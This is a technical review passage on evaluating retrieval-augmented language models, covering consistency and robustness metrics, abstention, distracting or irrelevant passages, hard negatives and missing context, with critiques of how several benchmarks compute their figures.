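The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure outcome, *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of ¼ when *p* is ½. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36.

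Two systems with the same accuracy can differ widely in outcome consistency. One that succeeds at the same 60% of tasks every time scores 1, while one with a 60% chance of success on every task scores 0.04. The first is easier to manage because its operators can find out which tasks it fails and send those to a person. But a system that is always wrong also scores 1. Outcome consistency also doesn't measure what happens when the context changes. The model in the ten-question example scores 1 under both the clean and the altered context if its answers in each context stay the same from run to run.

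It also needs enough runs. With the five runs per task that Rabanser and colleagues used, a task that succeeds half the time will score 0.2 on average, not 0.

Measures based on correctness also miss changes from one wrong answer to another. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) compares the answers themselves. A DeepSeek model answered 400 questions twice with a small search index and twice with a larger one that included all of the small one's documents. Answers from different indexes disagreed in meaning in 21.1% of comparisons, while answers from the same index disagreed in 10.9%. The difference of about 10 points estimates how much disagreement the new index added to the usual variation between runs. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

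On 40 of the 400 questions, the model gave one answer both times with the small index and a different answer both times with the large one. For example, "The Devastator" became "The Executor", the name of another ship. Some of the other changes were improvements, and Ning and Li's measure doesn't distinguish these from changes for the worse. A shop that has just re-indexed its site can still use the measure as a signal to check the answers that changed.

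### Does retrieval help, and does the amount matter?

A developer has to decide whether to retrieve documents at all, how many to include and in what order. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure for each decision. Let *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) be 1 if the model answers question *q* correctly with *k* passages in order *o*, and 0 otherwise. Let *f*(*q*, 0) be the same score when the model answers without retrieved passages.

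The no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which retrieval does no harm:

$$\text{NDR}=\text{average of }\mathbb{1}\big[f(q,k,o)\ge f(q,0)\big]$$

The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. Retrieval size robustness is the share of cases in which the model does at least as well with *k*<sub>*i*</sub> passages as with every smaller number tested:

$$\text{RSR}=\text{average of }\mathbb{1}\big[f(q,k_i,o)\ge f(q,k_j,o)\text{ for all }j<i\big]$$

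Retrieval order robustness uses the standard deviation σ of the results when the same passages appear in different orders:

$$\text{ROR}=\text{average of }\big(1-2\sigma_o[f(q,k,o)]\big)$$

Cao and colleagues applied these measures to 11 models from 2024 and early 2025. They took 1,500 questions from three public datasets and retrieved between 5 and 100 passages from Wikipedia with two search methods. They presented each set of passages in three orders (the search engine's, reversed and shuffled) and used another language model to grade the answers. Every model scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Cao and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies that found much weaker robustness with artificially constructed documents. They conclude that developers can usually add retrieval without worrying much about the number or order of passages.

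These no-degradation rates overstate robustness, however, because retrieval can't worsen an answer that was already wrong. A model that answers only 20% of questions correctly from memory will score at least 80%, even if retrieval makes it get all of those questions wrong. This also helps explain why some larger models had lower rates than smaller ones, since they knew more answers from memory and so had more to lose. Dividing the number of losses by the number of questions the model answered correctly from memory would make the comparison fairer.

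Size robustness has the same weakness, because a model that is wrong with every number of passages gets a perfect score. A single change from right to wrong can also count several times. If six sizes are tested, a model that is right with 5 passages and wrong with all larger numbers fails all five comparisons. Order robustness is easier to interpret. With three orders, a question scores 1 if the results all agree and about 0.06 if one differs, so the average is close to the share of cases in which order made no difference.

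Accuracy generally rose as passages were added, but despite their high scores, models got many questions wrong that they had answered correctly with fewer passages. Mistral-Large answered about 14% of all questions correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it, and its overall accuracy was lower with retrieval than without. To estimate the effect of these errors, Cao and colleagues considered a hypothetical system that always keeps the better of the answers with and without retrieval. It would have raised the accuracy of both Mistral-Large and o3-mini by about 12 points.

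That estimate may be too high, because keeping the better of two randomly varying replies improves the score even if retrieval has no effect. For a question with a 50% chance of a right answer, at least one of two independent attempts is right 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues subtract this kind of variation with their noise floor, but none of the three formulas does.

A prompt can also raise these scores while lowering accuracy. When Cao and colleagues put the model's closed-book answer into the prompt as a draft, robustness improved consistently, but the best accuracy achieved with retrieval was sometimes lower. The draft presumably discouraged the model from changing its answer, even when it should have.

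### Abstaining too often and too seldom

A system can avoid wrong answers by always abstaining, so a tester also needs to report how often it answers. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct.

Both figures depend on how many questions should have been answered. Suppose a test has 100 questions, with sufficient context for 80 of them, and the system may use only the documents. The results for two imaginary systems are as follows.

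| | Cautious system | Eager system |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient context: right answer | 56 | 70 |
| Sufficient context: wrong answer | 4 | 8 |
| Sufficient context: abstains | 20 | 2 |
| Insufficient context: answers anyway | 2 | 14 |
| Insufficient context: abstains | 18 | 6 |
| Coverage | 62% | 92% |
| Selective accuracy | 90% | 76% |

The cautious system and the eager one give nearly the same number of acceptable replies, 74 and 76, but their errors are very different. The cautious system abstains on 25% of the questions it should answer, and the eager one on 2.5%. When the context is insufficient, the cautious system answers 10% of questions and the eager one 70%.

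Which system is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer again earns one point and a wrong one loses *c*, the cautious system scores 56 − 6*c* and the eager one 70 − 22*c*, so the cautious system scores higher when *c* exceeds 0.875. For a shop that has to honour whatever return period its assistant quotes, *c* is probably well above that.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on flawed context and found some overconfident and others too cautious. On tasks with several documents, the accuracy of refusals fell below 50% even for frontier models of the time. In one test in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), the model abstained in all 147 runs with irrelevant passages. It had instructions to answer only from its context, so abstaining was correct under the documents-only ideal, but it was a serious loss under the ideal that lets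 a model also use its memory.

One pair of figures for coverage and selective accuracy describes only one setting of a system. If the system gives each answer a confidence score, its operator can raise the threshold for answering, which lowers coverage and, if the scores are informative, raises selective accuracy. Comparing two systems at the same coverage, or plotting their selective accuracy at every level of coverage, is therefore fairer.

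Whether a confidence threshold works depends on what Rabanser and colleagues call predictability, which has two parts. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches the success rate, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right on 70% of questions and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate, so it would refuse every question at a threshold of 75% and answer every question at a threshold of 65%.

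The Brier score covers both parts. Rabanser and colleagues use a form of it that equals 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. The model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time scores 0.79. A model with the same accuracy that states 95% confidence in its right answers and 30% in its wrong ones scores 0.97, and any threshold between 30% and 95% separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

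### Averages and rare disasters

Rabanser and colleagues average their scores for consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score, but leave safety out. To calculate safety, they multiply the probability of breaking a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtract the result from 1. A system that causes the worst possible harm in 1% of its tasks would still score 0.99, and averaging that with the other scores would make the danger even harder to see. They therefore treat safety as a constraint that a system must meet whatever its other scores.

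The same reasoning applies when some errors, such as overstating a return period, are more harmful than others. A shop could limit how often its assistant may overstate the period, rule out every model that exceeds that limit, and compare the remaining models by average reliability.

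## What does irrelevant material do to answers?

Adding an irrelevant passage to a prompt should not change the answer. Researchers have tested this since at least 2023, first with extra sentences in arithmetic problems and later with whole documents, old conversations and made-up words. The loss of accuracy ranges from almost none to very large, depending mostly on how closely the added text resembles something useful.

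### Early experiments

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems. For example, a problem might read, "Anna has 12 apples and eats 3. Her brother is 9 years old. How many apples are left?" The additions sharply reduced the accuracy of the models of the time. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did sampling several answers and taking the most common one. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built artificial problems in which they could control the distractions exactly, and found that distractions affected both the steps a model chose and the arithmetic within them.

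In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) studied this question in retrieval. They gave a model questions that people had typed into Google, along with the Wikipedia passage containing the answer and other passages around it. Some of these were near matches, which scored highly in the search but didn't contain the answer. For a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse, a near match might describe the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse. Near matches lowered accuracy, but passages drawn at random from a store of 21 million sometimes raised it, by up to 35%.

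This result may not mean that engineers should pad their prompts with random text. The experiment used small models with at most 7 billion parameters, compressed to save memory. The prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, and the software cut off every reply after 15, so a model that began with a few polite words could run out of space before it reached the answer.

In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and found the same benefit under the original conditions. They then tested newer models using their chat format, removed the five-token instruction and allowed 100 tokens for the reply. Accuracy with the correct passage alone improved, and the benefit of random passages shrank or disappeared. Truncated and malformed replies accounted for a substantial share of the errors, so the random passages may have changed the form of the replies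 more than the models' use of the evidence. The newer models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit for larger ones, but it leaves little reason to add random passages to a prompt.

### Kinds of irrelevant text

Studies use the same words for different things. *Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than 11,000 questions, uses "distracting" for a good passage with a key fact replaced by a false one. Cuconasu and colleagues use it for a near match, which may be true. The table sorts the main kinds of passage, with invented examples for the customer who asks how long she has to return her laptop.

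| Kind of text | Example | Name in the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless | "qovim treb lunzak" | Pseudo-words |
| Unrelated | "Tea grows best in acidic soil." | "Random" in Cuconasu and colleagues, "irrelevant" in *Magic Mushroom* |
| Hard negative | "Every laptop carries a 24-month warranty against manufacturing faults." | "Distracting" in Cuconasu and colleagues, "inconsequential" in *Magic Mushroom* |
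| Falsified | "You may return a laptop within 90 days of delivery." | "Distracting" in *Magic Mushroom* |

Falsified text bears on the question, so it doesn't count as noise here. *Magic Mushroom* also has a "low quality" category, which mixes false passages on the right topic with badly formatted ones.

Among the truly irrelevant kinds, hard negatives should do the most damage. The sentence about tea is easy to rule out because it shares nothing with the question, but ruling out the warranty period requires recognizing that it applies to repairs and not to returns. Failed searches also tend to retrieve hard negatives, because search ranks passages by their similarity to the question.

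To illustrate how this happens inside a model, *Magic Mushroom* tracks attention, the weights with which a model combines information from different parts of its prompt, while Llama 3.1 8B answers a question about a Greek goddess. The unrelated passage receives little attention at any stage. The hard negative competes with the good passage for attention through successive layers, and the falsified passage receives more and more attention until the model answers incorrectly. This is a single question, and attention weights are only a rough guide to what determines an answer.

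The benchmark's main experiment supplies ten passages and varies how many are bad, mixing all four of its categories of bad passage. Llama 3.1 8B, graded by GPT-4, scored 84 out of 100 when all ten passages were good, 74 when five were, 45 when one was and 18 when none were. It scored 37 without retrieval, so ten bad passages were much worse than no passages.

Much of that damage came from the false text. When the same study added one category at a time, unrelated passages did the least harm, and performance held up until about nine in ten passages were bad, except when the passages were falsified. The good passages also make the test easier because they paraphrase each other. At 50% noise the model still sees the answer five times, and a real search may not repeat it that often.

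The paper overstates the harm done by a small amount of false text. It reports that falsifying 10% of passages reduced correctness to about 41% for Llama 3.1 8B with SKR, a method meant to limit the effect of noise. But in the paper's own results, the same model and method scored only 41.5% with no noise, so correctness fell by only about one point.

### NoisyBench

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested a wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, draws 2,766 questions from 11 datasets. Three involve answering from retrieved documents, three test reasoning in science, mathematics and logic, three test for social bias and for signs of self-awareness or a survival instinct, and two simulate customer service with software tools. Each question appears in four settings:

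- with nothing added
- with 100 random documents
- with 20 random past conversations
- with a hard negative

The datasets on retrieved documents already included hard negatives. For the other datasets, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote long passages intended to make a problem harder without changing its answer. Most of the added texts were over 12,000 tokens.

All seven models scored lower in every noisy setting, and hard negatives caused the largest average drop for each. Lee and colleagues report that hard negatives reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score by 38.3% and that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a much smaller model, by 80.6%.

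These percentages depend heavily on the type of average. The paper uses the harmonic mean, which for *n* scores *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*n*</sub> is

$$H=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}1/x_i}$$

The harmonic mean is calculated from the reciprocals of the scores, so one near-zero score can dominate it. The small DeepSeek model's score on the retail customer-service test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, while the reciprocals of its other ten scores add up to only about 0.49. That one test lowers the harmonic mean to 6.3, although the ordinary mean of the 11 scores is 26.8. The ordinary mean without any added text is 48.5, so it fell by about 45%.

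The next table compares the reported falls with those in the ordinary mean, calculated from the same scores.

| Model | Random documents: reported fall | Random documents: ordinary mean | Hard negatives: reported fall | Hard negatives: ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0% | 7.5% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 8.2% | 35.4% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.3% | 15.2% | 34.2% | 24.7% |
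| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1% | 13.0% | 30.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.2% | 14.3% | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 21.9% | 43.9% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 25.4% | 80.6% | 44.7% |

The harmonic mean is a defensible measure because it penalises a model that fails completely at one kind of task, but an 80.6% fall in it doesn't mean that the model lost four-fifths of its right answers. The ordinary mean still shows substantial harm, and hard negatives remain the worst setting for every model.

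For the underlying scores, most of the tests use pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, with *k* set to eight if the original test doesn't specify it. The customer-service tests instead require every attempt to succeed. With eight attempts, a model that is right half the time would score 99.6% under the first rule and 0.4% under the second. Neither score shows the 50% accuracy that a user who asks once would get.

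In the paper's table, hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94.0 to 60.5, and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7. The paper's text attributes both falls to random distractors, but the table lists scores of 90.0 and 87.0 for the two models with random documents. Random text did cause large falls on the survival-instinct test, where gpt-oss-120b fell from 84.7 to 49.5 with random documents and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 84.4 to 53.7 with random conversations. DeepSeek-R1 kept a perfect score on that test with random documents, so the effect differs greatly between models.

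The hard negatives written by Gemini also deserve some caution. A language model screened them to check that they neither changed nor revealed the correct answer. It's unclear how well this worked, because the screening instructions describe each one as an incorrect answer option, though most are long documents. Text written specifically to confuse a model is also probably harder to ignore than most search results.

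Lee and colleagues also tested whether the length of the added text explained the harm. They mixed different kinds of distractor while keeping the total length the same, and the mixtures did more harm than any one kind alone. When they grouped the distractors by similarity to the question, accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as similarity rose. That comparison included both random and deliberately confusing text, so the groups may differ in more than similarity.

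Larger models generally cope better with irrelevant material, but only up to a certain size. Lee and colleagues found that robustness improved with size in the Qwen3 family, but the results at 14 and 32 billion parameters were nearly identical. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Caldas Velasquez and de Souza, 2025) tested 13 models on questions about journalism and found that open models with about 70 billion parameters tolerated noise as well as the best closed ones. In *Magic Mushroom*, size mattered mainly when good passages were scarce. With one good passage in ten, Llama 3.1 70B scored 59 and the 8B version scored 45, but with ten good passages the 8B version was slightly ahead.

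### Meaningless text and changed answers

*The Illusion of Robustness* appears to contradict NoisyBench. In it, Zhang and colleagues placed 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words, made from random letters, in front of questions from four difficult benchmarks. These pseudo-words contain almost nothing relevant to the questions. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

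Individual answers were less stable. The next table shows results for six of the eight models on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Instability (INS) again measures changes in both directions, and worst-tail degradation (WTD) measures losses on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Both have the noise floor subtracted.

| Model | Accuracy with nothing added | Change in accuracy (points) | INS (points) | WTD (points) |
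|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0% | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4% | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Mistral-Large-3 lost only three points overall, but on the 19 worst-affected of the 190 test questions, its chance of answering correctly fell by an average of 53 points. The split-run check that Zhang and colleagues use for WTD gave a drop of 62 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 40 to 75. The loss is clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain with so few questions.

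Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest INS of any model on any benchmark, and most of the change was an improvement. Nonsense raised its accuracy on GPQA by 8.5 points, and Cuconasu and colleagues also found gains from random passages. But the same nonsense lowered its accuracy by 2 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, so these results don't support adding nonsense as a remedy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely changed on GPQA, but its average accuracy fell by 5.9 points on SimpleQA.

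The affected questions hardly overlap between models. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the changes in one model had an average correlation of 0.00 with those in another. Zhang and colleagues also listed each model's most degraded questions and compared the lists in pairs. On average, 9% of the questions on either list were on both, compared with about 5% for lists drawn at random.

This low correlation doesn't seem to be due to random error, because within a single model, the changes measured in one half of the runs had an average correlation of 0.73 with those in the other half. The fragile questions are therefore specific to each model. A shop that switches its assistant to a different model has to identify the fragile questions again.

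It is also hard to predict which questions will change. Questions that judges considered ambiguous were no more likely to change than others. Questions on which the model was already inconsistent tended to change somewhat more, with a correlation of 0.21, but the change could be in either direction.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-5.4 with random web pages, random tokens, and earlier questions and answers. All three caused instability, but the earlier questions and answers produced the highest INS, perhaps because their format was closest to the task's. Training also seems to matter. In separate tests with shorter added text, the version of Google's Gemma 4 12B trained further to follow instructions had a WTD of 40.7 points, compared with 24.5 for the version without that training.

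### Reconciling the two studies

Both studies include gpt-oss-120b and GPQA, so their results can be roughly compared. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pseudo-words lowered the model's accuracy by 2.1 points. In NoisyBench, its score fell by 2.9 points with random documents, 5.0 with hard negatives and 12.3 with random conversations. The drops for pseudo-words and random documents are close, although the studies used different scoring rules and reasoning settings. Lee and colleagues set the model to reason at length, while Zhang and colleagues set it to reason as little as possible. The large effect of random conversations also fits the high INS that Zhang and colleagues found for earlier questions and answers.

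The biggest losses in NoisyBench come from tests where the model needs the added text to answer. On MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several documents, hard negatives reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84 to 33. The model has to read the distractors to find the evidence, whereas it can answer a GPQA question without using any of the added text. The shop's assistant is in a position much closer to MultihopRAG.

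The models also differ in age. NoisyBench tested models from 2025, while GPT-5.5, the most consistently stable of the non-reasoning setups that Zhang and colleagues tested, is newer. NoisyBench may therefore overstate the harm to current models. But the pseudo-word experiment included no hard negatives, so it doesn't show that newer models can handle them.

The rest of the disagreement comes from the measures. A percentage fall in a harmonic mean exaggerates losses when one score is close to zero, while a change in average accuracy hides individual losses when gains offset them. The results are compatible once these differences are taken into account. Unrelated text usually lowers a strong model's score by only a few points, but it corrects some answers and makes others wrong. Hard negatives cause more errors than they correct, especially when the model has to find its evidence among them.

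### Does longer reasoning help?

The two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether writing out their reasoning before answering protects models from irrelevant material. Zhang and colleagues found that it mostly does. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced its INS and WTD. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its INS on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its WTD from 19.7 to 6.4. However, going from medium to high effort did not further reduce WTD for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4's calculation errors largely disappeared, but it still sometimes applied the wrong rule or solved a different problem from the one asked.

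Lee and colleagues found that, with hard negatives, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy for every model and test they examined. They generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. Without distractors the pattern was mixed, and on some tests longer answers were more accurate.

Their experiment doesn't establish that the extra reasoning caused the errors. The model determined the length of each answer, and an answer may be long because its reasoning had already gone wrong. Sorting the answers to the same question controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but not for this problem. Zhang and colleagues set the level of effort in advance, which better tests the effect of more reasoning.

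The test used only pseudo-words, which give a model little to reason about. With them in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b at high effort reasoned less, using 1,631 tokens on average instead of 2,041. In NoisyBench, however, models wrote more as the distractors became more similar to the question. A model can spend a long time working out whether a plausible passage matters, and may wrongly decide that it does.

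Some reasoning therefore looks better than none, at least against meaningless text. Testing whether more reasoning does harm with hard negatives would require running the same model on the same hard negatives at several fixed levels of reasoning effort.

### The number and order of passages

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the right one is in the prompt, but it also brings in more hard negatives. In Muthyam's test on 500 questions, the search found the right source 73% of the time with two passages and 83% with five. Answer quality peaked at three passages. F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one, was 0.51 with two passages, 0.54 with three and 0.43 with five.

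This result does not establish that three is the best number in general, because the model, FLAN-T5-base, was small and old, and the software cut its prompts off at 512 tokens. With five passages the average prompt was already 470 tokens, so many must have reached the limit. The question came after the passages, so truncation could have removed part of it. Muthyam mentions truncation as a possible cause. Cao and colleagues gave larger models up to 100 passages and found that accuracy generally rose with the number.

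Extra text can affect answers even when it has no content. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which whitespace alone degraded performance. In their own tests, ten tokens of nonsense changed some answers. Longer nonsense usually had a larger effect, though GPT-5.5's WTD stopped growing after 100 tokens. Short and long nonsense also affected different questions. For GPT-5.4, the changes with 10 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08 with those for 10,000, so testing with a little added text doesn't identify the questions that will fail with a long prompt.

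The effect of passage order depends on the model. In *Magic Mushroom*, Llama 3.1 8B did equally well wherever the good passage was, while Qwen2.5 7B tended to miss it in the middle of the prompt. Earlier research had found the same weakness in other models and named it "lost in the middle". When most of the passages were bad, putting the good one next to the question helped. A system can try to do this with a reranker, but if the reranker ranks a hard negative first, the misleading text ends up next to the question instead.

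The position of the question also matters. Lee and colleagues normally placed it after the added text, and performance fell the most when they moved it in front of the random conversations. Models tended to reply to the last message in those conversations instead of answering the question. Lee and colleagues recommend putting retrieved material first and the question at the end.

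## What happens when information is missing or the question is ambiguous?

A model can ignore irrelevant passages if the relevant one is also in the prompt. If the search misses the relevant passage, the model has to detect that it is missing, and then abstain, give a partial answer or rely on what it learned in training. Information is also missing when a question is ambiguous, but in that case the missing detail is what the person meant.

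### The first clear measurements

Joren and colleagues used their sufficiency labels to separate failures of the search from failures of the model. They took 452 questions about changing facts from FreshQA, a dataset that includes web pages people chose to support the answers. They added 500 questions each from Musique and HotPotQA, which often require combining several facts. The context was sufficient for 77% of the FreshQA questions but for fewer than half of the others.

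Software first searched each reply for a correct answer. If it found no clear match, a language model classified the reply as correct, wrong or an abstention. Text matching alone would wrongly reject "Jerry Buss" when the answer key lists "Gerald Hatten Buss".

Retrieved context made the models more accurate overall, but they also abstained less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident, and so more likely to give a wrong answer when it should abstain.

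These drops alone don't establish that, because a model should abstain less when its context contains the answer. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where a model that abstained on exactly the questions with insufficient context would have an abstention rate of about 23%, close to Gemini's 18.6%. To judge Gemini, we would need to know whether it abstained on those questions.

The 115 cases labelled by people provide more direct evidence. The context was insufficient in 52 of them, and the table shows how often each model gave each type of reply in those cases.

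| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 26 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 32 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 28 | 19 |

There were too few cases for small differences to mean much, but wrong answers were clearly common. Even with sufficient context, Gemini was wrong 14.3% of the time, GPT-4o 12.7% and Claude 3.2%, so better retrieval would prevent only some of the errors.

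### Right answers from insufficient context

When the context was insufficient, the same models did much better on the three larger datasets than on the human-labelled cases, probably because those cases were chosen to be hard to answer without the right context. The 35–62% success rate mentioned earlier is a summary for the larger datasets, and the detailed results range from 33.3% for Claude on FreshQA to 61.4% for GPT-4o on Musique.

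Joren and colleagues examined the correct answers and found several explanations:

- Some questions had only two possible answers, such as whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year.
- Others offered a short list of options, such as which of two bands has more members.
- Sometimes the model's memory filled a gap. One question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context described a video game of that name and mentioned that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.
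- Sometimes the model guessed the intended reading. A question about "the spouse of a cast member" of a film didn't specify which cast member.
- Some answers required cross-referencing long lists, and some cases were labelling errors.

They think the main reason is that the models already knew many of the answers. However, they didn't count how often each explanation applied, and some correct answers remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without documents.

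A correct answer can therefore contain an unsupported claim. If a model answers "yes" to the eclipse question from pages that don't mention this year, the answer may be right, but nothing in the prompt supports it. A grader that checks only the final answer will miss this.

### When memory can't help either

Joren and colleagues used questions that have known answers, so a model could often answer them correctly without the documents. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tried to rule that out. They collected the wiki for the video game *Minecraft* as it stood on 31 March 2025 and let models search only that version. They wrote 300 questions about features from later pages and 700 that the old pages could answer. To check whether a model might have learned the later facts in training, they asked it the 300 questions without retrieval.

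One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The old wiki covers leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, but not copper. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that the item wasn't recognised in the game and would therefore provide 0 points. The correct figure is 4. Thakur and colleagues classify this as a premise denial rather than an abstention, because the model treats something it can't verify as false.

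The next table gives averages over 27 models, some of which they tested both with and without extended reasoning.

| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Retrieval made models abstain more here, whereas it made them abstain less in the 2024 experiments. The results are compatible because Thakur and colleagues measured abstention only on questions that the models should have declined, while the 2024 rates also included questions that the new context could answer. Also, without documents, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every FreshQA question, so its rate could only fall, but the models in *DeclineCraft* seldom abstained without retrieval. A retrieved list of horse armour that didn't include copper may have helped them detect that they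 lacked the answer.

Further searching reversed part of the gain in correct abstention and barely improved accuracy. When asked about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, for example, gpt-oss-120b abstained after the first search, then searched again and based an answer on a passage about Magma Cubes. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, since extra searches add text and also require the model to judge whether it has enough information. But retrieving ten passages instead of five in a single search also lowered correct abstention.

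Larger models answered more questions correctly, but Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size or release date and how often it abstained correctly. All the questions concern one game, so the averages may not apply to questions about a shop's policies or a company's files.

### Does reasoning help a model notice the gap?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. It treats missing context and unclear intent as separate categories, alongside false premises, outdated facts, matters of opinion and questions that nobody can answer. Most of the tests don't involve retrieval, but the same gaps occur with retrieved documents. For example, someone may ask how much medicine a dog needs at 5 milligrams per kilogram without stating the dog's weight.

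How well the models recognised when to abstain varied widely between question sets. They abstained on nearly all the questions in a set with no known answers, but almost never on a set of medical questions with missing details. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on their average success at abstaining.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training improves accuracy. When the researchers deleted the facts needed to solve a problem, the reasoning models often invented them.

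The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found the same pattern in reasoning models, which register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to state this. Rewarding correct answers may contribute. In a series of models released after each stage of training, the models abstained less often after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

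The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old. Giving one of the reasoning models more reasoning tokens improved its accuracy but not its abstention, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Thakur and colleagues ran a newer and broader test on 13 models that can run with or without extended reasoning. Without retrieval, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in eight of them and increased it in none. With one search, the effect varied between models.

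Even the result without retrieval depends on which replies the grader counts as abstention. Reasoning often changed "I don't know" to "that item doesn't exist", and Thakur and colleagues report that their findings on reasoning change if both count. For the laptop customer, it makes more sense to count only "I don't know". If the shop adds a new warranty after its index was built, "we have no such warranty" could cost her money, while "I can't find that warranty" would prompt her to check.

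### Partly covered questions

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* tests models on three-part questions when the supplied material covers only some of the parts. One question asks whether a visa applicant must pay the UK's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether family members are covered. In one version, the material covers the first and third parts but doesn't describe what the surcharge pays for. A model might then conclude, without support from the material, that healthcare is free for the whole family.

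With no instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts of questions that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to use only the material and point out any gaps reduced these rates to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama. The high initial rates therefore reflect the models' default behavior rather than an inability to stay within the material. With the instruction, however, Llama also withheld 7% of the answers that the material did cover.

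The remaining errors were subtler. A model might turn "many job sites prohibit bots" into a plain "no", or "most programmes require 6.5" into a requirement of 6.5. With Haiku as the judge, such additions affected 2% of covered parts for Haiku itself and 8% for Llama. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the rates for the same replies were 17% and 19%. People also find it hard to decide what counts as an addition. The author's labels matched Haiku's on 20 of 30 parts and Sonnet's on 22. The study is a pilot, with only 30 cases by one author, but it shows that a reply can look well grounded and still overstate its source.

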